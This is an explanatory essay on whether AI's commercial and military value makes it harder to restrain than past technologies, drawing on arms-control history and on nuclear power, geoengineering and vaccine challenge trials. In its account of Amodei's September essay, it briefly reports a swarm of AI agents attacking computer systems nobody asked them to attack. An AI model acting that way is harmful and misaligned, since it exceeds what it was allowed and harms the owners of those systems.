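# Does AI's economic value make it harder to forgo than past technologies?

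## What does the argument from economic value claim?

People who want governments to limit artificial intelligence (AI) point to precedents for restraint, meaning a deliberate decision to forgo, delay, ban or limit a technology that people could build or use. For example, Italy bans nuclear power. No government has tried to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a form of geoengineering, although it might be cheap. Nobody has developed human cloning in the generation or so since it became feasible.

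People often argue that the technologies given up in the past were not worth much to the people who gave them up or had good substitutes, while advanced AI could bring enormous profits and military power. If so, the past cases are poor guides to AI, and many who accept this conclude that nobody can hold AI back.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, wrote that there were "literally trillions of dollars per year" to make from AI, and that this money was already defeating even simple safety measures. The trap, he wrote, is that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to impose any restraint on it.

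Amodei has a stake in the matter because he runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and earns its revenue from AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, though with an operating loss. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so a belief that AI is worth trillions was convenient for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that someone in Amodei's position should not set the terms on which his own industry slows down. Self-interest is at best a partial explanation of what Amodei wrote, because he was also asking for regulation of his own business, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him calling AI companies themselves a serious risk.

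### Models, training and agents

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from data. During training, a developer uses large numbers of specialised chips to adjust the model's internal settings until it performs well. Models improve fairly predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Developers can therefore make models more capable quite directly by spending more money. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

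Running a trained model is a separate activity from training it. Customers send requests, the model produces answers, and the company charges for them. The same chips can do both. Amodei expects that the resources needed to train a very powerful model could later run millions of copies of it. The difference matters for restraint because a government could stop the training of new models and leave the existing ones on sale.

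Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an AI agent carries out long tasks by itself. Amodei has in mind agents that work for hours, days or weeks and ask for clarification when they need it, much as an employee would. Much of the expected profit would come from these agents, since a company could pay for one instead of a worker.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument needs a premise that its supporters often leave unstated, the third one below.

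1. The technologies that societies gave up had little military or commercial payoff, or had substitutes that were nearly as good.
2. Advanced AI has a very large payoff and no comparable substitute.
3. The size of the payoff largely decides whether restraint succeeds.
4. Past successes are therefore weak evidence that anyone could restrain AI.

The third premise could be true for three reasons. The first is temptation, because the more valuable a technology is, the more anyone who abstains gives up. The second is rivalry. Amodei argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. The third is political, since a rich industry can pay to fight regulation. These mechanisms call for different remedies. For example, a treaty that binds every competitor would address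 rivalry but would not make AI any less valuable.

Some evidence suggests that factors other than payoff also matter. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a study by the research group AI Impacts, examines three valuable technologies that people held back: geoengineering, nuclear power, and "challenge trials", in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by enforceable rules. Regulators also expected blame if they approved something that went badly but little credit if it went well, so they held out despite potential benefits worth many billions of dollars. The study covers only three cases, and the author calls parts of the analysis speculative. But if norms and regulators held these technologies back, a large payoff makes restraint harder without ruling it out.

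Even if we grant all three premises, the fourth step is weaker than the conclusion people tend to draw from it. If no precedent fits AI, then we can't tell from history whether restraint would work. Concluding that it would fail requires further evidence, such as a record of serious attempts to stop comparable technologies, all of which failed.

### Value to whom, and compared with what?

"Payoff" can mean at least three quantities. Social value is a technology's total benefit to society, whoever receives it. Captured value is the part that the developer or owner can keep. Incremental value is how much more the technology is worth than the best available substitute, which is what a society loses by giving the technology up.

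Suppose a power plant yields benefits of $100 million a year, and the next-best plant would yield $95 million. Then

incremental value = $100 million − $95 million = $5 million a year.

A country that gives up a plant yielding $100 million a year and builds one yielding $95 million loses $5 million a year. If the next-best plant yielded only $20 million, the country would lose $80 million a year, even though the plant it gave up is just as good in both cases.

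Now suppose the owner of the first plant keeps $30 million of the $100 million as profit, and the rest reaches customers and neighbours as cheap power and cleaner air. If the first plant is banned and a competitor builds the second, the country loses $5 million, but the owner loses the full $30 million and will probably fight the ban accordingly. Fierce opposition from an industry is therefore a poor measure of what society would lose.

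A benefit can also be vast when nobody is in a position to charge for it. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion, but it is unclear who would collect the money. Across its three cases, AI Impacts could not tell whether the real temptation was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion, and it considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The argument from economic value holds up fairly well here, because the people who made the decision may have given up very little in some precedents that look like huge sacrifices.

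AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. A technology qualifies only if some actor might have expected to capture substantial value from it but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. An army's restraint would not count if it dropped a weapon because the weapon kept injuring its own soldiers.

The large figures for AI are mostly revenue figures. Amodei imagines AI developers, chip makers and companies that build on AI together taking in about $3 trillion a year. According to Karpf, Anthropic has been boasting of a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion, meaning all the sales open to it in principle. Captured value is what remains of revenue after costs, and Anthropic's operating loss shows how far it can fall below revenue. Neither figure subtracts the value customers would get from what they would do without the product.

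What people would use instead depends on who stops developing or using AI. If one company stops training new models while its competitors continue, its customers can switch to a rival's model that is about as good. Society loses little, but the company may lose most of its business. If every company stops at once, customers can keep using the current models. A society that gave up AI altogether would have to use human labour and ordinary software, which is by far the most expensive of these options.

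Substitutes can also improve. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that nuclear power was restricted because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power did the same job for nearly the same price. (They wrote for their company Mechanize, whose business is automating work.) Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, drew a different lesson from energy in his reply, *Technocalvinism*. He argues that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, but governments and investors funded renewable energy until it could compete. If he is right, people can deliberately lower the incremental value of a dangerous technology by improving its substitutes. It is much less certain that anyone can do this for AI, because the substitute would have to match a technology whose selling point is that it can do almost anything.

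### Kinds of restraint

Forgoing a technology means not developing it, or not using it, for an indefinite period. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed forgoing artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their bill would ban it, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to a Chinese news report by 龙, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. The report covers a September 2026 CBS interview in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said a complete ban was the wrong direction because the medical breakthroughs would then never come.

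Delay is milder, because the technology still arrives, though later than it could have. For example, researchers ran the first challenge trial for covid vaccines only after several vaccines had won approval by the ordinary route. A ban on use forbids some or all applications but leaves the knowledge in place. Italy's ban on nuclear power, for example, did not stop France from building reactors.

Two further kinds come up in the debate about AI. A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable models, usually while existing models stay in use. A capability cap is a lasting limit on how capable AI systems may be, or on the computing power developers may use to train them. Under either one, companies could keep selling their existing systems. A long record of failed prohibitions would therefore be weak evidence about the prospects of a pause, and a successful two-year delay would be weak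 evidence about whether a society could give up AI for good.

Over time, limits on using a technology can also slow its development. Producers' costs normally fall as they build more. AI Impacts argues that regulation and public opposition, by limiting the number of nuclear plants, deprived the industry of experience that would have made later plants cheaper and safer. It is unsure how far this would hold for AI, where developers may be able to make dangerous progress with very little deployment.

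Amodei has consistently opposed stopping AI but has become more willing to slow it. In January he called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He saw room only for a "slight moderation", which democracies could manage if they denied advanced chips to authoritarian states. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability across the industry, but said this did not mean halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed that legislation include speed limits.

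He rejects forgoing or pausing AI but now supports a form of delay. His estimate of the danger had grown, while the economic payoff had not shrunk (Anthropic's revenue was rising). His proposal is far from becoming law, but his change of position conflicts with the idea that payoff alone determines how much restraint people in the industry will support.

### Harder, different in kind, or impossible

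The mildest conclusion is that AI is harder to restrain than less valuable technologies were. Because this is a claim about degree, a few valuable technologies that societies did hold back would not refute it. Testing it requires comparing many technologies, including those that people tried and failed to stop, to see whether restraint was rarer, later or less complete when the economic value was higher. There is little evidence available for such a comparison. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that AI Impacts has investigated and eleven plausible ones, from airships to fracking, that it has not. Since the list includes only technologies that people did not pursue, it cannot by itself show how often restraint fails.

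One might instead argue that AI is different in kind, so the methods that restrained past technologies would not work on AI however hard governments pushed. Supporting this claim requires naming a property that AI has and the restrained technologies lacked, then showing that this property would make those methods fail. Generality is one candidate. Barnett and colleagues argue that machines can in principle do any task, so AI would raise productivity in nearly every field, and a nation without it would quickly fall far behind. This version of the argument would be seriously weakened if any society had given up an earlier technology that was equally general.

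Some of the other candidates have nothing to do with money. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. It also points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint that mostly works would not be enough. Both differences are reasons to expect trouble with AI, but they don't support the argument from economic value because they would also apply to an AI that earned nothing.

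The strongest conclusion is that restraint is impossible. Barnett and colleagues come closest to it. They write that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail where it brings "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", but they allow that delaying it or regulating its use may be possible. Someone could therefore accept their whole case and still think a pause feasible. Amodei's January statement sounds gentler but is broader, because he also ruled out slowing development substantially.

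One clear counterexample would refute a claim this general, and Barnett and colleagues consider human cloning as a candidate. They set it aside because cloning would take decades or centuries to yield a competitive advantage, and only about one generation has had the chance to try. Drago objects that nothing could ever refute such a position, since its defenders can say that any technology people left undeveloped was unimportant. That seems too harsh for cloning, because anyone can check that the payoff is slow without knowing whether people went on to develop it. The objection does hold wherever people judge the payoff afterwards. A fair test would first set the technology's value from estimates made before the decision, and only then look at what happened.

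Even if every past effort at restraint had failed, stronger efforts might still succeed. Anyone who claims that restraining AI is impossible must therefore explain why those would fail too. Amodei offered a reason in January, when he wrote that there was no meaningful way to enforce a halt on authoritarian countries. Yet his plan to deny those countries advanced chips assumes that outsiders can hold back their AI programmes for at least a few years.

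## Did states give up only weapons they could do without?

The argument from economic value rests on the premise that societies gave up only technologies with little payoff or with good substitutes. Weapons are a good test of this because governments have been trying to restrain them for centuries. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) collected 44 attempts, from ancient Hindu bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report for the Center for a New American Security.

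Scharre and Lamberth explain the results by how desirable and how feasible restraint was. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and threats to stability or the social order. A government also has to weigh its wish to keep the weapon against its wish that its enemies had none. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on desirability.

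Two legal scholars had already drawn up their own lists. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, used six criteria to judge whether states would soon agree on rules for autonomous weapons. He thought it unlikely, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. In his model, weapons are harder to regulate if they are very effective, if armies have already deployed them widely, or if they cause wounds that military hospitals know how to treat. Notoriety makes regulation more likely, while novelty has sometimes helped and sometimes hindered it. Powerful states often try to regulate disruptive weapons, those that could upset the balance of power, but they rarely succeed.

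Crootof (2015) found eight features that seem to help a ban:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering
- it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians
- it is not very effective
- armies can reach the same goal by other means
- the ban is clear and narrow
- earlier rules covered similar weapons
- the public and campaign groups care about it
- enough states, including those that make or use the weapon, are committed to the ban

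According to Scharre and Lamberth, Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. Crootof doesn't go quite that far. She declines to weigh her factors and calls the commitment of states the best indicator of a ban's success. But she does find that most failed bans targeted extremely effective weapons that no other weapon could replace at the time. By her account, an effective but replaceable weapon should be much easier to give up, because its incremental value is low.

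### Useful weapons with substitutes

In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. Scharre and Lamberth have no doubt that such lasers would have been useful in war, and they find the ban's logic strange, since the law allows soldiers to kill an enemy but not to blind him. But the ban is narrow, so an army that obeys it gives up very little. Armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily, and Crootof notes that US troops in Iraq used them in 2006 on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. It is also legal to blind someone by accident while attacking optical equipment.

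Expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body and make a larger wound, stop a person better than ordinary bullets, so police forces and hunters prefer them. Yet armies have mostly kept to an 1899 ban on using them in war, though they can still use ordinary bullets. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban as largely successful, but Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, takes it as evidence that the laws of war are fragile when enforcement is weak.

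Poison gas is a harder case because armies had already used it on an enormous scale. A declaration of 1899 banned shells that spread gas. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine at Ypres from canisters that soldiers opened by hand, and argued that this was legal because it had fired no shells. Both sides were soon firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome. In 1925 states agreed to ban its use. The major powers still entered the Second World War with stocks of gas, but they hardly used it on the battlefield.

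Gas still had military value, since the threat of it alone forces soldiers to wear masks in which they struggle to breathe, see and shoot. Scharre and Lamberth think the powers held back because each expected retaliation in kind and none expected gas to decide a battle. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, they point out that the rule's simplicity also helped, because enemies could follow "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much and where. Britain planned to use gas against occupied ports if Germany invaded, but expected explosives to work better on the beaches.

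Restraint was weakest where the victims could not retaliate in kind. Japan used gas in small amounts against China, which had none, and Bashar al-Assad's forces have used it on Syrian civilians. Most states have nevertheless gone further than the 1925 rule by joining a 1993 convention that also bans making and storing chemical weapons. By 2022, its members had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks under international supervision. Crootof treats the ban as a counterexample to the claim that no one can ban an effective weapon. She also reports that many people attribute it to gas being of little use to powerful states, which have newer weapons. Both views can be true, because gas was effective but the states whose consent mattered most had better weapons.

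The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 after concluding, as Crootof notes, that they had limited military effectiveness. It seems to have given up something it could do without. The Soviet leadership evidently saw these weapons differently. It signed the 1972 convention banning their development and storage while it was building a massive secret programme that continued into the 1990s. The convention does not provide for inspections, so a government that suspects cheating can only complain to the UN Security Council.

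### Guns in Japan and nuclear weapons

Guns were plainly useful in Japan before 1600. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After Tokugawa Ieyasu united the country in 1603, his government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, became almost their only customer, and paid them salaries whether they made guns or not. Production fell to a few dozen large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years, in a country with half a million samurai. This arrangement lasted about 250 years.

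Samurai culture favoured the sword, but Scharre and Lamberth consider Japan's political situation decisive. It had weak neighbours and, apart from one brief rebellion, no serious internal enemies, so there were no battles in which guns would have helped. In England, Henry VIII restricted guns to the rich in 1523, but he went to war with France in 1543 and authorised them for every male aged 16 or over. Japan needed guns again when American warships arrived in 1853 with 64-pound cannons. Its coastal guns were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds. The Tokugawa government fell in 1867, and its successor rapidly modernised the armed forces.

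Nuclear weapons have no substitute. They are more horrible than poison gas by almost any measure, and Scharre and Lamberth say they haven't been abolished because of their military value. But the states that own them have accepted many limits. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear tests and the number of weapons they held, and agreed to keep them off the seabed and out of space. Under a treaty in force since 1970, most other countries promised never to acquire them.

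At the time, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, and today there are nine. Most governments are doing without the most powerful weapon ever made, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that states give up only what is useless to them. Part of the reason is that nuclear weapons are hard to build, so many of these countries gave up something they could not easily have had. They also received a promise of access to civilian nuclear power. Still, many observers credit the treaty with rolling back or containing nuclear ambitions in several countries, including Libya, South Korea and South Africa.

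### Rules that broke down in war

The rules on submarines failed largely because obeying them made a submarine nearly useless. Under the law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and see to the safety of the crew. A submarine depends on stealth, is vulnerable on the surface, and has no room for extra people. German submarines followed the rules at first in the First World War, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram surfaced submarines, which made giving a warning dangerous. Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in February 1915, and in May a submarine sank the liner Lusitania without warning, killing more than 1,000 people. After nearly two years of alternating attacks and restraint, Germany lifted all restrictions in January 1917.

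States reaffirmed the same rules in 1930 and 1936. In the Second World War, merchant ships also had radios and could report a submarine's position to British warships, and the rules collapsed again. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked better than rules about how to use them. That seems optimistic, since Russia proposed a ban in 1899 and Britain proposed one in 1921–22, and neither could get the other powers to agree.

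The bombing of cities did not work very well, which makes it an awkward case for the view that states keep whatever works. In 1940 Germany and Britain were both trying to limit their air attacks on each other to military targets, although British bombing was so inaccurate that many bombs hit the surrounding city. In August several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler responded with the Blitz, and each side believed it was retaliating. Tens of thousands of civilians died, but morale did not break on either side.

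Airmen had expected more from bombing. The head of the Royal Air Force claimed, apparently without evidence, that its effect on morale was twenty times the physical damage. But Scharre and Lamberth find no sign that the political leaders of either country thought bombing would bring a quick surrender. They attribute the failure to restrain bombing to accident, anger and a rule that limited bombing without banning it. A pilot could break "military targets only" by accident, but could hardly break "no gas" that way.

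### Was verification the real obstacle?

Rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money if they agreed to hold fewer arms. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they seldom do because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help plan an attack. If this is the main obstacle, whether states will limit a weapon depends less on its value than on whether rivals can inspect it without making its owner easier to attack.

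In their model, one state could secretly build arms and another watches it. With no inspectors, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides jointly save from the deal, G is what the cheating state gains from the new weapon, k is the cost of building it, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

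Without discounting, if λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the temptation is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the expected loss is only 2.8 and the deal fails. At 30 percent, the loss is 3.7 and the deal holds. If the weapon becomes twice as valuable, so that G = 80, the temptation rises to 7 and the watching state needs about a 67 percent chance of detection for the deal to hold. Military value still matters in this theory because rivals have to watch each other more closely when a weapon is worth more.

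Inspections can raise the chance of detecting cheating. According to the paper, if they revealed nothing of military use besides cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the watching state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. It would be no worse off for having tried, and both sides would save money in the meantime. But real inspections do reveal other things of military use, and a deal becomes impossible when catching a cheat requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow.

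This reasoning treats arms as an expense that both sides would rather avoid. It does not cover a technology that also earns its owner money in peacetime. Even with perfect inspections, each side would still have a reason to keep pursuing it.

The best evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument comes from the years between the world wars. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships, which they could not easily do without. The treaty did not provide for inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and journalists could see the work. Talks on limiting armies and air forces failed. A factory could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want them to find out how low its stocks of war material had fallen. All these forces were valuable, so value alone can't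 explain why states limited only the ships.

Similarly, during the Cold War, a 1964 proposal to freeze the superpowers' missile forces failed, but a later deal on comparable limits succeeded once each side could count the other's missiles by satellite. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not give Soviet inspectors the same access. They settled for more limited inspections, which included a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

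Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so to protect Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. The obstruction led American officials to conclude that he was hiding weapons.

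Verification explains much less about rules for the conduct of war. The sinking of the Lusitania by Germany and the bombing of London were obvious without inspections, and restraint collapsed anyway. Verification also doesn't explain why Japan let its guns decline, since no rival was watching. Nuclear weapons fit either explanation. Scharre and Lamberth think states keep them because they are so valuable. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, abolition is also much harder to police than a limit, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when there are no others than when each side has a hundred.

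### How closely does restraint follow low value?

Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if there were some violations. Of the 44 attempts they examine, 24 were successful or generally successful and six failed. Three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, five had mixed or partial results, and the outcomes of three ancient bans are unknown.

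The appendix that lists these outcomes does not include military value, so the table sorts the 30 clear successes and failures by the military value described in the case histories or, for biological weapons, in Crootof's account.

| What states tried to restrain | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (limits, not abolition) | 7 | 0 |
| Other weapons or uses with clear military value | 9 | 5 |
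| Weapons or uses with little value, or none described | 8 | 1 |

The five failures in the middle row are a medieval papal ban on the crossbow, the 1899 ban on gas shells, the proposed ban on submarines, the rules for submarine warfare, and a 1980 set of rules on land mines. City bombing is the only failure in the bottom row. Restraint nearly always succeeded where the value was low, but it also succeeded in nine of the fourteen cases where the value was clear. The correlation is real but loose, and the exact numbers are easy to overinterpret. Gas accounts for four entries, and two of the nuclear successes concern space and the seabed, where the weapons might have added little. The histories were also written afterwards, so a weapon that states gave up may look less useful in them than it did to those states at the time.

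The grading is generous as well. The treaty on cluster bombs counts as generally successful, although Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia, which are not members, have used such bombs since it was signed. The 1997 ban on land mines gets the same grade, although the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Crootof writes that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out, but she still considers the mine ban a possible exception to the rule that effective weapons survive. When she wrote this, the United States had already promised to stop producing and acquiring the mines the treaty bans.

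The 44 cases probably understate the correlation because they include only attempts at control, and most of the time states arm without any agreed limits. Governments have seldom tried to ban ordinary rifles or artillery, so some of the weapons they value most are missing from the count.

A weapon's value over its alternatives seems to predict whether states gave it up better than its usefulness alone does. Armies that gave up blinding lasers kept dazzlers, and those that held back gas had explosives. Where a weapon was valuable and hard to replace, the successes were mostly limits on its number, spread or location, and some were temporary. The naval treaties lasted about 14 years, until Japan, which had long resented its smaller share, let them expire. The ban on American and Russian intermediate-range missiles lasted from 1987 to 2019 and ended after Russia violated it. In the 44 cases,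 the great powers never permanently abolished a weapon that they considered decisive and could not replace.

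## Have commercially valuable technologies ever been held back?

With civilian technologies, the main temptation is money. Barnett and colleagues think that societies give up such technologies only if the technologies have good substitutes or pay off slowly. Their October 2025 essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. We can check their thesis against history.

Drago points out that this thesis is narrower than the essay's opening claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever it chooses. His counterexample to the broader claim is that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never built carts.

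Part of the evidence for the thesis is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman found the same method of smelting aluminium, and in 1876 lawyers for two rival inventors of the telephone filed patent papers on the same day. These cases suggest that inventions come quickly when nobody tries to block them, but they provide little evidence about what happens when people try.

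Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts investigated three technologies that people tried to hold back, and AI Impacts lists the possible losses to society from holding back each one. For geoengineering, the loss is $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. For nuclear power, it is $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in the countries that resisted it. For covid challenge trials, it is $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in total. These are rough orders of magnitude, and the methods behind them differ a good deal.

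### Geoengineering

In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger assumed that reflecting sunlight with particles in the stratosphere would prevent most of the damage from climate change. He weighed this benefit against the cost of the injections and up to about $100 billion a year for side effects, such as weaker solar power and possibly slower crop growth. These costs are small beside a benefit of trillions of dollars, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of climate damage. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* describes the effects of climate change on human societies so far as marginal. Anyone who expects them to stay marginal will value geoengineering much less.

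Scientists held geoengineering back at first. Until 2006 they observed a taboo on publishing about it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers appeared a year. Resistance then shifted to experiments. Between 2010 and 2023 researchers twice tried to arrange outdoor tests of stratospheric injection, but neither took place. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and the reports they write for the UN's climate panel do not recommend experiments, so government agencies rarely fund them. Environmental groups also campaigned against individual tests. Without tests nobody can measure the risks, and large countries seem unwilling to go ahead without knowing them.

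At least one startup has openly broken the norm against solar geoengineering. In April 2022, Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California, hoping they would burst and begin to cool the planet, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. One entrepreneur can evidently defy the norm, but a few balloons are far too few to change the climate.

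Geoengineering is a hard case for the thesis of Barnett and colleagues because it has no cheap substitute. A fast enough move away from fossil fuels would also work, but Heninger expects it to cost significantly more. The thesis still holds because most of the damage the particles would prevent is decades away, even though they would act within months or years. AI Impacts accepts this delay as a reason why nobody has used the technology yet, but the delay doesn't explain why scientists avoided even small-scale research.

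### Nuclear power

For nuclear power, Heninger had to estimate what American reactors would cost under different rules. His second *Resisted Technological Temptation* study for AI Impacts (2023) starts from a price of $150 per megawatt-hour for electricity from new reactors. About 80 percent of that, or $120, is the cost of construction, and South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. With Korean construction costs, the price would be

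$30 + $120 / 4 = $60 per megawatt-hour,

compared with $70–160 for coal. Another estimate he cites puts well-regulated nuclear power at $30 and coal at $50. Heninger settled on a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour and assumed that a fifth of American electricity, which totals about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, could switch from coal to nuclear:

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year.

That is about 4 percent of what Americans spend on electricity. Each year, the switch would also avoid about $30 billion in climate damage and 20,000 premature deaths. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour (a million megawatt-hours), compared with about 0.03 for nuclear power.

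The result depends heavily on comparing nuclear power with coal. If the reactors replaced natural gas, the direct saving would be close to zero, and the lives saved would fall to about 2,000 a year. By 2022 gas supplied 40 percent of American electricity and coal only 20 percent. The estimate also assumes that cheaper reactors would be as safe as existing ones. Guerra, a supporter of nuclear energy quoted in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, says nuclear energy is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong. If so, some of the cost added by regulation went toward keeping the death rate low.

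The United States never banned nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The country has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both in Georgia and both started in 2013. Heninger doesn't know whether anti-nuclear activists intended this slowdown or whether regulators just had no reason to care if plants were built.

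Regulation also slowed learning. For many technologies, the cost falls by a roughly constant fraction each time total production doubles. If it falls by 20 percent per doubling, ten doublings cut it to about 11 percent of its starting value. Reactors seem to have followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to limit construction and small-scale experiments with design. In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), which AI Impacts cites for this history, Peter Lang calculated that nuclear power might cost about a tenth as much if the early trends had continued until 2015.

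Lang extrapolates a trend from the industry's first years over more than four decades, so his figure is not a reliable forecast. But if he is right about the direction, reactors are expensive today partly because societies held them back. Restraint can therefore be a cause of low incremental value as well as a result of it. Someone who looked only at current prices might wrongly conclude that societies gave up little by holding reactors back.

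Germany and Italy went further and closed reactors that were already running. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, mass protests led Angela Merkel's government to phase out nuclear power. According to a study that Heninger cites, closing half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths a year. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was $0.2 billion a year. Italy closed its four plants after a referendum in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster. A later government, which wanted to build new plants, put the cost of that decision at more than €50 billion. In 2011, 94 percent of voters rejected its plans.

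Barnett and colleagues' explanation, that nuclear power had substitutes, is convincing for the United States in the age of cheap gas. It is less convincing for coal, which matches nuclear power on price only if one ignores the harm from its smoke. Access to fuel also doesn't fully explain which countries gave up nuclear power. France had no oil and turned to nuclear power after the oil crisis of 1973, but Italy gave it up even though it also had to import most of its fuel.

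### Challenge trials for covid vaccines

AI Impacts blames the lack of covid challenge trials on review boards, the committees that must approve research on people. Like other regulators, these boards get more blame for harm than credit for benefits. AI Impacts thinks the trials might have saved more than a month. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports an estimate of one to eight months, worth between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

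Challenge trials might have saved little time. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, traced how each company and agency made its decision and found that ethics mattered less than the speed of ordinary trials. Pfizer and Moderna began enrolling volunteers for their large field trials in July 2020, and the virus was spreading so widely that enough of them caught it for the companies to announce results in November. The US government spent more than $18 billion on developing and manufacturing vaccines. It chose which candidates to back and paid for production before the results were in, and challenge trials could have informed both decisions.

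A challenge trial needs a specially made strain of the virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a contract for one in August 2020, but the strain wasn't ready until after the first vaccines were authorised. Johnson & Johnson was behind its rivals and feared that the virus would become too rare for a field trial, so it paid for its own strain. It never needed it, because its field trial enrolled 45,000 people by mid-December without major delays. Only Britain went ahead with a challenge trial during the pandemic, with £33.6 million from the government. Its researchers estimated the risk of death for a healthy 30-year-old at 1 in 250,000, and infected the first volunteers in March 2021.

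Supporters of challenge trials reply that officials could have prepared sooner. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's work on infectious diseases, called the trials a "Plan C or D", and Rosenheck agrees that manufacturers could probably have made the strain faster. Even so, a challenge trial would have struggled to beat vaccines that took only 11 months to develop and test. Rosenheck's account is more persuasive than the one based on review boards because it follows the dates of the decisions. If it is right, challenge trials probably could not have delivered the earlier vaccine that AI Impacts values at trillions of dollars. The case then fits the thesis well, since field trials were a very good substitute.

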